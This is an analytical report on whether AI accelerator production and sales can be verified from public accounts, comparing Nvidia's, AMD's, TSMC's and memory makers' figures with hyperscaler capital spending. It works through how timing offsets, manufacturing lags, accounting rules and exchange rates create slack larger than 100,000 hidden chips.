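AMD's Instinct accelerators are a smaller part of its business. In March 2026 it had $752 million of raw materials, $4.7 billion of work in process and $2.5 billion of finished goods. These balances also include ordinary server processors and chips for personal computers.

Instinct accelerators made up about 21 percent of AMD's revenue in 2025, but Epoch AI assumes they made up 40 percent of its inventory, within a range of 15 to 70 percent. It chose the higher share because AMD attributed most of that year's increase in inventory to advanced data center products. That range implies that AMD held between $375 million and $1.75 billion of finished accelerators. If each cost as much to make as a B200, that would be 59,000 to 273,000 accelerators. The difference between those two figures is about twice the size of the hypothetical program of 100,000.

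Epoch AI also has to treat AMD's work in process differently from Nvidia's. It estimates AMD's production at the end of 2025 partly from the accelerators AMD sold in early 2026. Many of those were still work in process in December, so adding the December balance would count them twice. Nvidia's sales for early 2026 were not yet available to the model, so Epoch AI used Nvidia's January inventory instead.

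Finished goods are a poorer guide to future sales at AMD than at Nvidia. AMD's finished goods rose from $1.1 billion to $2.2 billion in 2025. Its MI325X accelerator sold less well than expected, export controls disrupted MI308X sales, and its data center AI revenue fell in the first quarter of 2026. An increase in unsold stock could therefore come from weak demand rather than preparation for a secret delivery. A verifier would need to know which products were in the warehouse and how long they had been there.

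### Stocks that Google's and Amazon's partners hold

Google's and Amazon's manufacturing partners hold the unsold TPUs and Trainium chips, so the two companies' balance sheets don't show that inventory. Epoch AI instead estimates production from earlier volumes and a partner's sales forecast.

For Amazon, Epoch AI's method starts with estimates of 210,000, 250,000, 290,000 and 335,000 Trainium2 chips for the four quarters of 2025. Continuing that growth gives about 390,000 for the first quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI allows for an error of 30 percent either way. The true number could therefore be anywhere from 273,000 to 507,000, a range wide enough to include an extra 100,000 chips. More importantly, the method assumes that growth continued, so it would give the same estimate whether or not Amazon's partners had made extra chips.

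For Google, Epoch AI starts with Broadcom's forecast of $10.7 billion in AI chip revenue for its second fiscal quarter of 2026. It subtracts 40 percent for networking chips and assumes that Google's TPUs account for 85 percent of the remaining $6.42 billion, a share that outsiders can't check. The model uses the resulting $5.46 billion to estimate 441,000 TPUs for the first calendar quarter, with a range of 261,000 to 628,000. If the share were only 75 percent, TPU revenue would be $640 million lower.

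Epoch AI warns that leaving out inventory held by Broadcom and Amazon's partners probably makes its estimates for Google and Amazon too low, especially for HBM bought before packaging. Some of the HBM residual could therefore be memory waiting to go into declared TPUs. To rule that out, a verifier would need these companies to report their inventory by customer, including memory they had bought but not yet used.

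## Comparing vendors' sales with cloud companies' capital spending

Nvidia's sales to hyperscalers should also show up in the hyperscalers' capital spending. Of Nvidia's $107.6 billion of data center revenue for the quarter to October 25, 2026, $60.1 billion came from hyperscale customers and $47.5 billion from a category called AI Clouds, Industrial and Enterprise, according to secwatch.observer. On its August earnings call, Nvidia (2026) put the five largest hyperscalers' capital spending at nearly $800 billion for 2026, an average of just under $200 billion a quarter. Nvidia's hyperscale revenue equaled about 30 percent of that quarterly average.

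Most of the rest of cloud companies' capital spending goes to buildings, power equipment, ordinary servers and other companies' chips. A verifier has to estimate each of these amounts, and the combined error can reach tens of billions of dollars. The 100,000 undeclared B200s from the earlier examples would add only $3.5 billion to a vendor's revenue if sold, and nothing if the vendor kept them.

### From capital spending to accelerators

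The following formula estimates how much the hyperscalers paid Nvidia:

*E* = (*K* × (1 − *b*) × (1 − *s*) − *I*) × (1 − *m*)

*K* is total capex, and *b* is the share of it spent on land, buildings and power. *s* is the share of the remaining equipment budget spent on ordinary servers, storage and non-Nvidia networking equipment. *I* is the amount spent on in-house and AMD accelerators. *m* is the part of an AI server's price that goes to the server maker and its suppliers other than Nvidia. The estimate includes Nvidia's networking equipment because Nvidia's data center revenue includes it.

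Figures from two hyperscalers help estimate *b*. Microsoft said in October 2025 that roughly half of its latest quarterly capex had gone to short-lived assets, mainly GPUs and CPUs. Alphabet said that month that about 60 percent of its spending on technical infrastructure went to servers and 40 percent to data centers and networking equipment. A reasonable range for *b* is 35 to 50 percent, with a central estimate of 40 percent. This range is harder to apply to Amazon because its capex also covers warehouses and delivery.

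Neither company separated accelerators from ordinary processors, so *s* is mostly a guess. The comparison below uses a range of 15 to 35 percent, with 25 percent as the central estimate.

Estimates for *I* are better. Broadcom's forecast implied that Google would buy about $5.5 billion of TPUs in one quarter in early 2026. Amazon's 390,000 Trainium2 chips would add about $2 billion, assuming each cost $5,000. Allowing $1.5 billion for AMD's accelerators brings the total to $9 billion. The true figure could plausibly be between $6 billion and $12 billion, depending partly on whether it includes the servers that hold the TPUs.

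For *m*, Epoch AI cites a bill of materials for a server with eight H100s, the main accelerator of Nvidia's Hopper generation. The server sold for about 38 percent more than its accelerators alone, so everything else made up about 28 percent of its price. That is a sensible upper limit, because this share includes networking equipment that Nvidia may have supplied. Blackwell racks contain a lot of Nvidia's networking equipment, which suggests a lower figure. A range of 5 to 28 percent, with a central value of 15 percent, covers both designs.

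Multiplying *E*, which is in dollars, by the computing share of revenue and dividing by the computing revenue per accelerator gives the number of accelerators. Epoch AI estimates that computing products make up 80 to 85 percent of Nvidia's data center revenue, and that each B300 in a rack system brings in $38,000 to $49,000 of that computing revenue.

These prices are already going out of date. Shilov reports that Vera Rubin brought in $20 billion in its first quarter, but Blackwood (2026), in *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*, notes that Nvidia gave neither a shipment count nor an average system price. Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results* projects that each generation of equipment at a planned Ohio campus could include 1.5 million GPUs and bring in $150 billion to $200 billion. That is $100,000 to $133,000 per GPU, including networking and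 other equipment. The $20 billion would mean 200,000 accelerators at $100,000 each, or 440,000 at $45,000. The campus won't open until fiscal 2029 at the earliest, so the price of the first Vera Rubin systems may lie between these two figures.

### What counts as capital spending

Hyperscalers don't all measure capex the same way. In 2025, Microsoft's headline figure included finance leases (long leases that accountants treat much like purchases) and equipment the company had received but not yet paid for. Amazon and Alphabet reported the cash they paid during the quarter. Meta reported cash payments plus the principal it repaid on finance leases.

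The definition of capital spending can change the total considerably. For the quarter to September 2025, Microsoft reported capital spending of $34.9 billion but paid $19.4 billion in cash for property and equipment. Finance leases, mainly for large data center sites, made up $11.1 billion of the difference. The other $4.4 billion was probably mostly equipment that arrived before Microsoft paid for it. A verifier who added Microsoft's headline figure to Amazon's cash payments would be mixing two definitions of capital spending.

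Longer payment terms can widen the timing gap between vendors' sales and buyers' reported capital spending. In the quarter to July 2026, Nvidia's customers took an average of 60 days to pay, up from 45 the quarter before. Nvidia attributes the increase to extended terms on large agreements with certain investment-grade customers. It was selling about $1.06 billion of products a day, so the extra 15 days represent about $16 billion of sales. If the buyers count capital spending when they pay, up to $16 billion of their purchases, enough for more than 450,000 B200s, would move into the next quarter. Buyers that count equipment when they receive it would report no delay.

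Forecasts of total capex also differ. In May 2026, SemiAnalysis expected the capex of Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet to rise by 55 percent, or $225 billion, in 2026, which implies a total of about $634 billion. Nvidia's August forecast was nearly $800 billion, but it included a fifth company, presumably Oracle, and companies may have raised their plans over the summer. A verifier should wait for the actual accounts rather than use either forecast to look for missing chips.

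### Joint ventures and rented chips

Hyperscalers don't own all the data centers they use. In October 2025, Meta and funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital formed a joint venture to build Meta's Hyperion data center in Louisiana. Meta kept a 20 percent stake. The estimated $27 billion cost covers the buildings and long-lived equipment for power, cooling and connectivity. Meta can still buy the servers itself.

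A joint venture that pays for a company's buildings can make a verifier underestimate the company's chip purchases, even if its capital spending still includes every chip. Suppose a company normally spends $10 billion on buildings and $10 billion on equipment. If a joint venture pays $6 billion of the building costs, the company's capital spending falls to $14 billion. A verifier who still assumed that half went to buildings would estimate equipment purchases at $7 billion, which is $3 billion too low.

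Hyperscalers rent some of their computing power from AI clouds, smaller companies that specialize in running accelerators. Renting keeps the chips out of the hyperscalers' capex. Nvidia counts sales of these chips in its ACIE revenue rather than its hyperscale revenue, because the AI clouds buy them. A verifier comparing Nvidia's hyperscale revenue with the hyperscalers' own purchases would therefore be right to leave these chips out of both sides. But if the rental contract counts as a finance lease and the hyperscaler includes finance leases in its capex, the chips would appear only on the buyer's side.

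During the July quarter, Nvidia also moved one company from ACIE to hyperscale because the company's business model had changed. Nvidia (2026) restated earlier periods to match but didn't name the company. A verifier comparing the April figures as first published with the July figures would see a jump in hyperscale sales that came partly from relabeling.

### Who placed the order

Nvidia's filings describe its largest customers by their share of revenue, but the companies that place the orders may not be the ones that use the chips. Its direct customers include server makers and distributors, and Nvidia calls the companies that buy through them indirect customers.

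One direct customer accounted for $15.4 billion, or 16 percent of revenue, in the July quarter. Over the first half of fiscal 2027, three direct customers accounted for 16, 15 and 13 percent of revenue, a total of $78 billion. If one of them is a server maker that builds racks for several hyperscalers, its purchases won't match any single hyperscaler's capital spending.

Nvidia also breaks down its revenue by where its direct customers are headquartered. The April-quarter figures in this table are the first-half totals minus the July-quarter figures.

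| Headquarters of direct customer | Quarter to April 2026 | Quarter to July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $63.8 billion | $60.1 billion |
| Taiwan | $12.0 billion | $27.0 billion |
| China, including Hong Kong | $4.6 billion | $7.9 billion |
| Other | $1.3 billion | $1.3 billion |

Nvidia's revenue from American customers fell by 6 percent, although its hyperscale revenue rose by 13 percent. Its revenue from Taiwanese customers more than doubled. The most likely reason is that Taiwanese server makers placed more of the orders for equipment that American companies would eventually use. A verifier who assumed that chips are located where the customer has its headquarters would wrongly conclude that Taiwan had acquired a large number of accelerators.

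For fiscal 2026, Nvidia's *Segment Information* estimates that 76 percent of the data center revenue from Taiwanese customers came from end customers in the United States and Europe. If the same share applied to all $27.0 billion in the July quarter, the remaining 24 percent would be $6.5 billion, enough for 185,000 B200s at $35,000 each. Some of these chips may have stayed in Taiwan and others gone elsewhere in Asia, but the 76 percent figure doesn't show how many went to each.

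Nvidia's revenue from Chinese customers could also cause a false alarm. It was $7.9 billion in the July quarter, while shipments of Hopper data center products to China made up less than 1 percent of Nvidia's data center revenue, or under $0.9 billion. The $7.9 billion includes products outside the data center business, and Nvidia warns that the end customer and shipping location may differ from the direct customer's headquarters. The gap isn't evidence of $7 billion in smuggled accelerators, although customs records would be needed to trace where the products went.

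Server makers' accounts could help fill the gap. SemiAnalysis reports that the revenue of Taiwan's AI server makers was 97 percent higher in April 2026 than a year earlier, with Quanta's up 128 percent and Wistron's up 119 percent. But revenue can also depend on the type of contract. Suppose a rack sells for $3.3 million and contains $2.7 million of accelerators. If the server maker buys the accelerators, it records $3.3 million in revenue. If the cloud company buys them and pays the server maker only for the other parts and assembly, the server maker records $600,000. A verifier would therefore need to know how many racks were shipped and who bought the accelerators for each one.

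### Buyers that publish no capex

In August, Nvidia's finance chief estimated that customers other than hyperscalers accounted for about half of its data center business (Estrada, 2026). Their exact share was 45 percent in the July quarter and 44 percent in the October quarter. Nvidia adopted its new categories to separate large cloud customers from AI-native clouds, sovereign AI (computing that governments buy or support for national use) and companies that run their own equipment (Fortune, 2026).

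The $47.5 billion of ACIE revenue in the October quarter is equivalent to 1.36 million B200s at $35,000 each. Some buyers in this category, such as the AI clouds CoreWeave and Nebius, publish accounts that a verifier could add to the comparison. Private companies and government agencies may publish nothing comparable. A verifier who knew only the hyperscalers' purchases would have to leave the whole category in the residual.

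ACIE revenue is also growing quickly enough to hide a large sale. It rose by $7.2 billion between the July and October quarters. The 100,000 undeclared accelerators would account for about half of that increase, or 7 percent of the category's total. An unusually large order from one legitimate government customer could raise revenue by a similar amount. Later investigations of suspected diverters, such as Singapore-based Megaspeed, have therefore had to look at individual buyers.

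Where there is no capex data, electricity can give a rough estimate of GPU numbers. Nvidia's Ohio projection implies about 350,000 GPUs per gigawatt of computing capacity. According to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion*, Nvidia is working with Australian companies on a planned buildout of up to 2 gigawatts by 2027. At the Ohio ratio, 2 gigawatts would support about 700,000 GPUs. But power use per GPU changes between generations, and part of the buildout may never happen, so the estimate is more useful for deciding which sites to inspect than for reconciling Nvidia's sales.

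### When Nvidia finances its customers

A purchase is weaker evidence when the seller helped pay for it. Suppose Nvidia invests $1 billion in an AI cloud company, which borrows another $2 billion and buys $3 billion of Nvidia's equipment. Nvidia's revenue and the cloud company's capital spending both show $3 billion, and the accelerators are real, but a third of the money came from Nvidia.

Who funds a purchase doesn't affect a count of accelerators, as long as the verifier counts each sale once. But a buyer that depends on Nvidia for funding is not an independent check on Nvidia's accounts, because it has a reason to keep its records consistent with them. A verifier could reasonably give that buyer's capital spending less weight than that of a hyperscaler that pays for its own equipment.

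In the first half of fiscal 2027, Nvidia spent $42.4 billion on equity securities and had ACIE revenue of $72.5 billion. It held $99 billion of equity investments in July and had committed to another $25 billion. A verifier shouldn't subtract these investments from Nvidia's sales, because only part of the money went to companies that buy its chips, and those companies also spend money on staff and buildings.

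Nvidia also agrees to rent back equipment it sells to AI clouds, by committing to pay for cloud services. These AI cloud agreements totaled $36 billion in July and typically last six years. The AI cloud can stop providing the capacity to Nvidia and sell it to other customers at better rates. Nvidia says its commitment falls as it or those customers use the capacity.

The same accelerator can then lead to several payments. The AI cloud pays Nvidia for it, a tenant pays the AI cloud to use it, and Nvidia may receive a share of the rent. A verifier who added the AI cloud's capex to the tenant's spending would count the chip twice. Nvidia's share of the rent would also raise its revenue without the sale of a new chip. These amounts have been small so far. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia earned $2 billion from software and cloud services in 2024, compared with about $100 billion from computing.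 Epoch AI also says that Nvidia's cloud division mostly uses equipment that Nvidia sold and then rented back.

Guarantees are different because they may never lead to a payment. In August 2026, Nvidia agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion of OpenAI's lease and power payments at the Ohio campus. In return, the site will use Nvidia's equipment almost exclusively. The guarantees take effect in phases as data centers open, starting in fiscal 2029. Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026) reports Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief and interim chief executive, as saying that they apply only once financing, land, power and the purchase of computing equipment are under way. A verifier should count the guarantees as zero chips and zero revenue for 2026.

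The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* gives a total that can't be used to measure AI clouds' spending on chips, because most of it is a maximum future liability. "Neoclouds" is the industry's name for the newer AI clouds. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, breaks the total down into $164.5 billion of guarantees and other commitments and more than $7 billion of direct investments. The $164.5 billion is the sum of the $105 billion for OpenAI's campus, $3.5 billion of guarantees for AI clouds, the $36 billion of AI cloud agreements, and $20 billion of data center leases that Nvidia expects to pass on to others.

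### A worked comparison for early 2026

The first quarter of 2026 is a useful test because SemiAnalysis puts the combined capex of Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet at about $130 billion. Nvidia's nearest quarter ended on April 26, almost four weeks later. In that quarter, Nvidia's data center revenue was $75.2 billion, including $43.05 billion from hyperscale customers after the restatement.

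The table applies the formula with three sets of assumptions. The low case assumes that as little of the capex as possible went to Nvidia, and the high case as much as possible. Amounts are in billions of dollars except in the last row.

| Step | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total capex | 130.0 | 130.0 | 130.0 |
| After removing land, buildings and power (50%, 40%, 35%) | 65.0 | 78.0 | 84.5 |
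| After removing other servers and networking (35%, 25%, 15%) | 42.3 | 58.5 | 71.8 |
| After removing in-house and AMD accelerators (12, 9, 6) | 30.3 | 49.5 | 65.8 |
| After removing the server makers' part (28%, 15%, 5%) | 21.8 | 42.1 | 62.5 |
| Nvidia's hyperscale revenue | 43.1 | 43.1 | 43.1 |
| Unexplained revenue | 21.3 | 1.0 | −19.5 |
| Accelerators implied by capex | 360,000 | 810,000 | 1.4 million |

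The last row uses computing shares of 80, 82.5 and 85 percent and prices of $49,000, $43,000 and $38,000 per accelerator.

In the low case, Nvidia sold $21.3 billion more than the hyperscalers appear to have bought. A suspicious verifier could interpret this gap as 600,000 B200s sold to someone else. In the high case, the hyperscalers appear to have bought $19.5 billion more than Nvidia sold them. Both results come from the same published figures, and either could occur without anyone hiding anything.

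The middle case leaves $1.0 billion unexplained, but this figure depends heavily on the assumed shares. If ordinary servers and networking took 30 percent of the equipment budget instead of 25, the unexplained amount would rise by $3.3 billion, roughly the price of 95,000 B200s. Adding Oracle would lower it. If Oracle had spent $12.5 billion in the quarter and divided it as the others did, the expected payments to Nvidia would rise to $46.9 billion, $3.8 billion more than Nvidia's hyperscale revenue.

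The four assumptions are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. If their errors are independent, the combined range for the hyperscalers' payments to Nvidia is about $29 billion to $52 billion. That range is still about $22 billion wide, more than six times the value of the 100,000 hidden accelerators. Invoices or a breakdown of each company's equipment purchases would narrow it much more than a better estimate of total capital spending.

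The same middle assumptions give a similar result for the October quarter. With capex of $200 billion and spending on other accelerators scaled up in proportion, Nvidia should have received about $65 billion from hyperscalers, compared with the $60.1 billion it reported. Capex was rising in 2026, so capex for that quarter may have been above the annual average, which would widen the difference.

These calculations cover only Nvidia's hyperscale customers. In the April quarter, another $32.2 billion of data center revenue came from ACIE customers, and none of it can be checked against the four hyperscalers' capex. A verifier could account for part of that sum by adding the accounts of listed AI clouds. For private and state-backed buyers, the verifier would need Nvidia's customer list and delivery records from the server makers that supplied those buyers.

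## How much slack timing and accounting rules create

The comparison for early 2026 compared the hyperscalers' capital spending through March 31 with Nvidia's sales through April 26. If those sales were growing by 20 percent a quarter, the 26-day difference added about $2.2 billion to Nvidia's side, more than twice the $1.0 billion left unexplained under the middle set of assumptions. This is an example of slack, the mismatch that honest differences in timing, pricing and accounting can produce.

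### Quarters that end on different days

| Company | Quarter-end nearest to September 30, 2026 | Difference from September 30 |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC, SK hynix, Samsung | September 30 | None |
| Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta | September 30 | None |
| AMD | September 26 | 4 days earlier |
| Oracle | August 31 | 30 days earlier |
| Micron | Early September | About 4 weeks earlier |
| Nvidia | October 25 | 25 days later |
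| Broadcom | November 1 | 32 days later |

When sales are growing, a quarter that ends later contains more of them. The size of the difference is:

*shift* = (1 + *g*)^(*d* ÷ 91) − 1

Here *g* is the growth rate per quarter, *d* is the number of days between the two quarter-ends, and 91 is the number of days in a 13-week quarter. Nvidia's revenue rose by 20 percent in the quarter to January 2026, to $68.1 billion. Nvidia (2026) reported $81.6 billion and $96.2 billion for the next two quarters. Revenue then reached $115.8 billion in the quarter to October, so growth was 18 to 20 percent in each quarter. At 20 percent, a 25-day offset gives a shift of 5.1 percent. About $5.3 billion of the October quarter's $107.6 billion in data center revenue therefore comes from the later dates alone, enough to buy 150,000 B200s at $35,000 each.

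Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026) uses a simpler correction, converting Nvidia's fiscal quarters to calendar quarters by the number of days they overlap. The calendar quarter from July to September 2026 contains 26 days of Nvidia's July quarter and 66 days of its October quarter. Taking 26/91 of the July quarter's $96.2 billion in revenue and 66/91 of the October quarter's $115.8 billion gives $111.5 billion, which is $4.3 billion less than Nvidia reported for the October quarter. The calendar quarter has 92 days, one more than Nvidia's, which makes the correction to total revenue smaller than it would otherwise be.

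Both corrections assume that sales are smooth. Nvidia's new Vera Rubin systems brought in $20 billion in the October quarter, their first quarter of sales, so sales may have been concentrated near the end. The 25 days that fell in October were 27 percent of the quarter. If 35 percent of the quarter's revenue came in those days, the day count would put $8.7 billion in the wrong calendar quarter.

Nvidia's forecast of $130 billion for next quarter includes an extra week. Companies whose fiscal years consist of whole weeks need a 53rd week every few years to keep their year-end near the same date. If revenue is spread evenly over the quarter, the extra week adds $9.3 billion. Without it, the forecast would be $120.7 billion, which is 4 percent above the October quarter rather than 12. A verifier who missed the footnote about the extra week would look for foundry and memory purchases to support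 growth that came mostly from the longer quarter.

Because TSMC reports revenue monthly, a verifier can shift the foundry's dates instead. But TSMC breaks revenue down by process node only quarterly, so the verifier would have to assume that accelerators' share of revenue stayed the same from month to month. The monthly figures also show how uneven honest sales can be. Revenue fell by 6.5 percent from October to November 2025 (insideHPC, *TSMC November Revenue up 25% YoY*, 2025) and by another 2.5 percent in December (insideHPC, *TSMC Reports December 2025 YoY Revenue Up 20.4%*, 2026), so October's revenue was nearly 10 percent higher than December's.

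### The time between a component and a sale

Manufacturing lags shift the figures more than calendar differences do. The table shows the lags Epoch AI assumes between making or using a component and selling the accelerator. The last two columns apply the formula above at 20 percent growth.

| Component | Assumed lag | Range | Shift at the assumed lag | Shift across the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
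| Logic wafers | 10 weeks | 8–14 weeks | 15% | 12–22% |
| HBM | 8 weeks | 8–16 weeks | 12% | 12–25% |
| CoWoS packaging | 8 weeks | 6–10 weeks | 12% | 9–15% |

Epoch AI counts logic wafers and packaging at different points in production. It counts a logic wafer when TSMC completes and ships it, because TSMC's node figures come from shipments. It counts CoWoS packaging when a chip enters the production line, because analysts estimate packaging capacity, and a chip takes up capacity for as long as it is on the line.

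To correct for the lag, Epoch AI moves part of each quarter's sales back to the quarter before:

*U* = (1 − *a*) × *N*₀ + *a* × *N*₁

*U* is the number of accelerators whose components were used in a quarter, *N*₀ is the number sold in that quarter and *N*₁ is the number sold in the next. The fraction *a* is the lag divided by 13 weeks. It is 10/13 for logic wafers and 8/13 for HBM and CoWoS, which Epoch AI rounds up to two-thirds.

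Suppose a vendor sells 1 million accelerators in one quarter and 1.2 million in the next. The wafers TSMC completes in the first quarter supply 3/13 of that quarter's sales and 10/13 of the next quarter's, or about 1.15 million accelerators. A verifier who compared those wafers with first-quarter sales would count about 150,000 accelerators as missing, although the vendor sells them in the next quarter.

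The correction's accuracy depends on the lag estimate. If the true lag for logic wafers is 14 weeks instead of 10, the corrected figure is still nearly 6 percent too low, and if it is 8 weeks, the figure is 3 percent too high. HBM has the widest range of possible lags, partly because buyers may store scarce memory before using it.

Differences between fiscal calendars can also offset production lags. Wafers for the accelerators that Nvidia sold in the quarter to October 25 were ready, on average, in a 13-week period ending around August 16. TSMC's nearest quarter ended 45 days later, on September 30, so at 20 percent quarterly growth it should contain about 9 percent more wafers than Nvidia's sales required, rather than the 15 percent that the lag alone would produce. Micron's quarter fits much better because it ended about seven and a half weeks before Nvidia's, close to the eight-week lag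 for HBM. A verifier could compare Micron's published quarter with Nvidia's almost directly, but would need to adjust SK hynix's figures by about a month.

Sometimes the delay is much longer than usual. Nvidia wrote off its unsold H20 accelerators in the quarter to April 2025. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia completed 47 percent of them between December and February, so TSMC would have finished their wafers by the end of December. On that assumption, the wafers for about 300,000 accelerators appear in TSMC's 2024 accounts, while Nvidia's accounts show a write-off the following spring and never show a sale.

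A similar lag occurs further down the chain. If a server maker needs six weeks to build, test and deliver a rack, the cloud company records its purchase six weeks after Nvidia records its sale. At 20 percent quarterly growth, Nvidia's sales for a quarter would exceed the cloud company's purchases by about 9 percent, even if their fiscal quarters covered the same dates.

### Why a longer period helps less than it seems to

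Adding up several quarters removes the timing errors between them, because a wafer missing from one quarter appears in the next. The errors at the start and end of the period remain. These cancel if sales are steady, but growing sales leave a gap, because the wafers made this year for next year's accelerators outnumber those made last year for this year's. If growth is constant, this gap is the same percentage of sales over a year as over a quarter.

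Nvidia's revenue for the four quarters to October 25, 2026, was $361.7 billion. Allocating each quarter's revenue by days of overlap gives $346.2 billion for the 12 months to September 30. The $15.5 billion difference is 4.5 percent of the September figure, so the 25-day offset matters at least as much over a year as over the last quarter.

The size of this error depends almost entirely on growth:

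| Growth per quarter | Shift from a 25-day offset | Shift from a 10-week lag |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 1.3% | 3.8% |
| 10% | 2.7% | 7.6% |
| 20% | 5.1% | 15.1% |

A verifier can calculate these shifts in advance and subtract them. Irregular events are harder to predict, but the revenue they shift is a smaller share of the total over a longer period. If a storm delays three days of Nvidia's deliveries past the end of October, about $3.8 billion of revenue moves into the next quarter, slightly more than the $3.5 billion that 100,000 B200s would bring in. The delayed $3.8 billion is 3.3 percent of the quarter's revenue but 1.1 percent of the year's.

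Production and sales can also differ because a company's inventory changes. TSMC's *Consolidated Financial Statements for the Three Months Ended March 31, 2026* (2026) show inventory rising by NT$23.3 billion in one quarter, equal to 6 percent of the cost of goods sold. Declared wafer production could therefore exceed wafer sales by several percent. But over the full year to that date, inventory rose by only NT$18.1 billion, less than in that quarter alone.

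### When a sale counts

US and international accounting standards have essentially the same rule for sales, which is that the seller records revenue when the customer gains control of the goods. TSMC generally does so when it delivers them to the location the customer has specified. Samsung's *Financial Statements* and SK hynix's accounts follow the Korean version of the international standards, while Micron and Nvidia use the US rules. This difference explains little of the mismatch between a memory maker's accounts and Nvidia's. The contract matters more, because control may pass at the seller's factory or at the buyer's warehouse. In principle the buyer gains control when the seller gives it up, but a buyer that records goods only on arrival will be a few days behind.

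The same test can produce a much earlier date for custom goods. When the international standard took effect in 2018, TSMC wrote that some of its subsidiaries and associates would record revenue as they made the products, because customers were deemed to control the products during manufacture. If a foundry takes 13 weeks to make a wafer and records the revenue evenly over that time, it records its sales an average of six and a half weeks earlier than a foundry that waits for completion. If sales grew 20 percent a quarter, its quarterly revenue would be nearly 10 percent higher for the same output. TSMC's general policy is to wait for delivery, so the effect on its own accounts is probably small, but a verifier would still need to check the policy of each company in the chain.

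Payments are a worse basis for comparison than sales because customers pay after they buy. TSMC normally gives customers about a month to pay, and the amount they owed it rose by NT$78.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, or 7 percent of that quarter's revenue. Over the 12 months to March, the rise was about 3 percent of revenue. Nvidia's customers owed it $40.7 billion in April 2026 and $63.1 billion in July. A verifier who used cash receipts would therefore have missed sales equal to 23 percent of Nvidia's revenue in the July quarter.

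Prepayments probably matter less. Nvidia's prepaid expenses and other current assets rose by about $740 million between January and April 2026. Even if all of that were advances to suppliers, which is unlikely, it would equal 3 percent of the $24.9 billion that Nvidia added to its inventory that quarter. TSMC also subtracts estimated returns and rebates when it records a sale, so a buyer that waits for the actual rebate will record a higher price than TSMC does until the rebate arrives.

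### Whose revenue includes the memory

Accounting standards also determine how much of a product's value a company counts as revenue. A company that controls goods before passing them on records the full price (gross reporting). A company that only arranges the sale, or works on goods that belong to someone else, records its fee (net reporting).

TSMC's revenue per accelerator depends on who buys the high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI estimates that TSMC's part of a B200 costs about $2,000 and the HBM about $2,900. If Nvidia buys the HBM and sends it to TSMC for packaging, TSMC's revenue is about $2,000 per accelerator. If TSMC buys the HBM and includes it in the price, its revenue is at least $4,900. In that second case, a verifier who divided $4.9 billion of TSMC's revenue by $2,000 would count 2.45 million accelerators instead of 1 million, and adding the memory maker's revenue to TSMC's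 would count the HBM twice.

A vendor might instead sell the memory to its manufacturer and buy it back inside the finished chip. Under both sets of standards, an agreement to buy back a product that contains the original goods generally prevents the vendor from recording the first transfer as a sale. How the manufacturer accounts for the memory still depends on the contract. Differences like these last as long as the contract does, rather than reversing in the next quarter, and a change of contract looks like a sudden rise or fall in output.

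### Exchange rates and write-downs

TSMC's revenue in the last quarter of 2025 grew 5.7 percent from the previous quarter in Taiwan dollars but only 1.9 percent in US dollars, as heise online reported. The exchange rate accounts for the difference. A verifier who converted the quarter's NT$1,046 billion at the previous quarter's rate would get about $35.0 billion, $1.3 billion more than TSMC reported. Compared with the last quarter of 2024, revenue grew less in Taiwan dollars (20.5 percent) than in US dollars (25.5 percent). TSMC publishes its revenue in both currencies, so a verifier can avoid this error.

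Currency conversion is hard to avoid with SK hynix, which reports in won. US GAAP and IFRS both require a company to disclose the revenue from any customer that accounts for at least 10 percent of its total, though it needn't name the customer. Bizhankook's *SK Hynix Revenue from 'Single Customer' Increases 2.1x* (2026) reports that one customer bought 23.26 trillion won of products from SK hynix in 2025, and that the industry widely identifies this customer as Nvidia. This is one of the few published figures for sales between two specific companies in the supply chain.

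The purchases come to $16.6 billion at 1,400 won per dollar and $16.0 billion at 1,450. At $3,500 of HBM per working B200, which includes the memory lost in failed packages, the difference of about $570 million would be enough for about 160,000 accelerators. Using the year's average exchange rate doesn't remove this uncertainty, because it weights every month equally. SK hynix (2026) earned 34 percent of its 2025 revenue in the last quarter, and its sales to this customer may have been even more concentrated in that quarter.

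The figure is still a useful check on Epoch AI's estimate that Nvidia used $24.3 billion of HBM in 2025. SK hynix would have supplied about two-thirds of it, which is plausible for the largest HBM maker. But the customer may not be Nvidia, and the sales may include other types of memory. Nobody outside the two companies can reconcile their accounts without Nvidia's own figure for these purchases.

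Write-downs reduce the value of inventory only slightly in an ordinary quarter. Game Industry Library gives inventory provisions of $378 million for Nvidia's quarter to October 2025, about 2 percent of what Nvidia added to inventory. Provisions for the first nine months of that fiscal year, which included the H20 write-off, were $3.6 billion, or about 5 percent of the additions for the whole year.

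The two sets of standards also differ on what happens when prices recover after a write-down. Under the international rules, a company must restore the value of the inventory. Under the US rules, the inventory stays at the lower value, and the recovery appears only as a higher profit when the company sells the goods. Samsung and Micron could therefore report different book values for identical written-down chips after the market improved.

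### The missing exports in US GDP

Epoch AI's study of GDP describes a far larger mismatch that was unintentional. US investment in computing equipment has nearly tripled since 2023, to about $400 billion a year. Net imports of the same equipment rose by almost exactly the same amount, so the boom appeared to add roughly nothing to US output, which led Epoch AI to look for a mistake.

In Epoch AI's example, Nvidia pays foreign contractors $10,000 to make a chip and sells it to a foreign server maker for $40,000. The server maker then sells it to an American data center owner for $50,000. Nvidia has added $30,000 of value by designing the chip in the United States.

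| | What GDP statistics should include | What they include |
|---|---|---|
| Spending by the data center owner | +$50,000 | +$50,000 |
| US exports | +$30,000 | $0 |
| US imports | −$50,000 | −$50,000 |
| Contribution to US GDP | +$30,000 | $0 |

The import price includes Nvidia's $30,000, but no export offsets it. The sale isn't in customs records because the chip is already abroad when Nvidia sells it. The sale doesn't count as an export of intellectual property either, because TSMC never pays Nvidia for the design. Another category covers goods that a company buys and resells abroad in the same condition, but the chips don't qualify because packaging turns bare dies into accelerators. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), the agency that compiles US GDP, told Epoch AI that neither customs documents nor any other source has information on such transactions.

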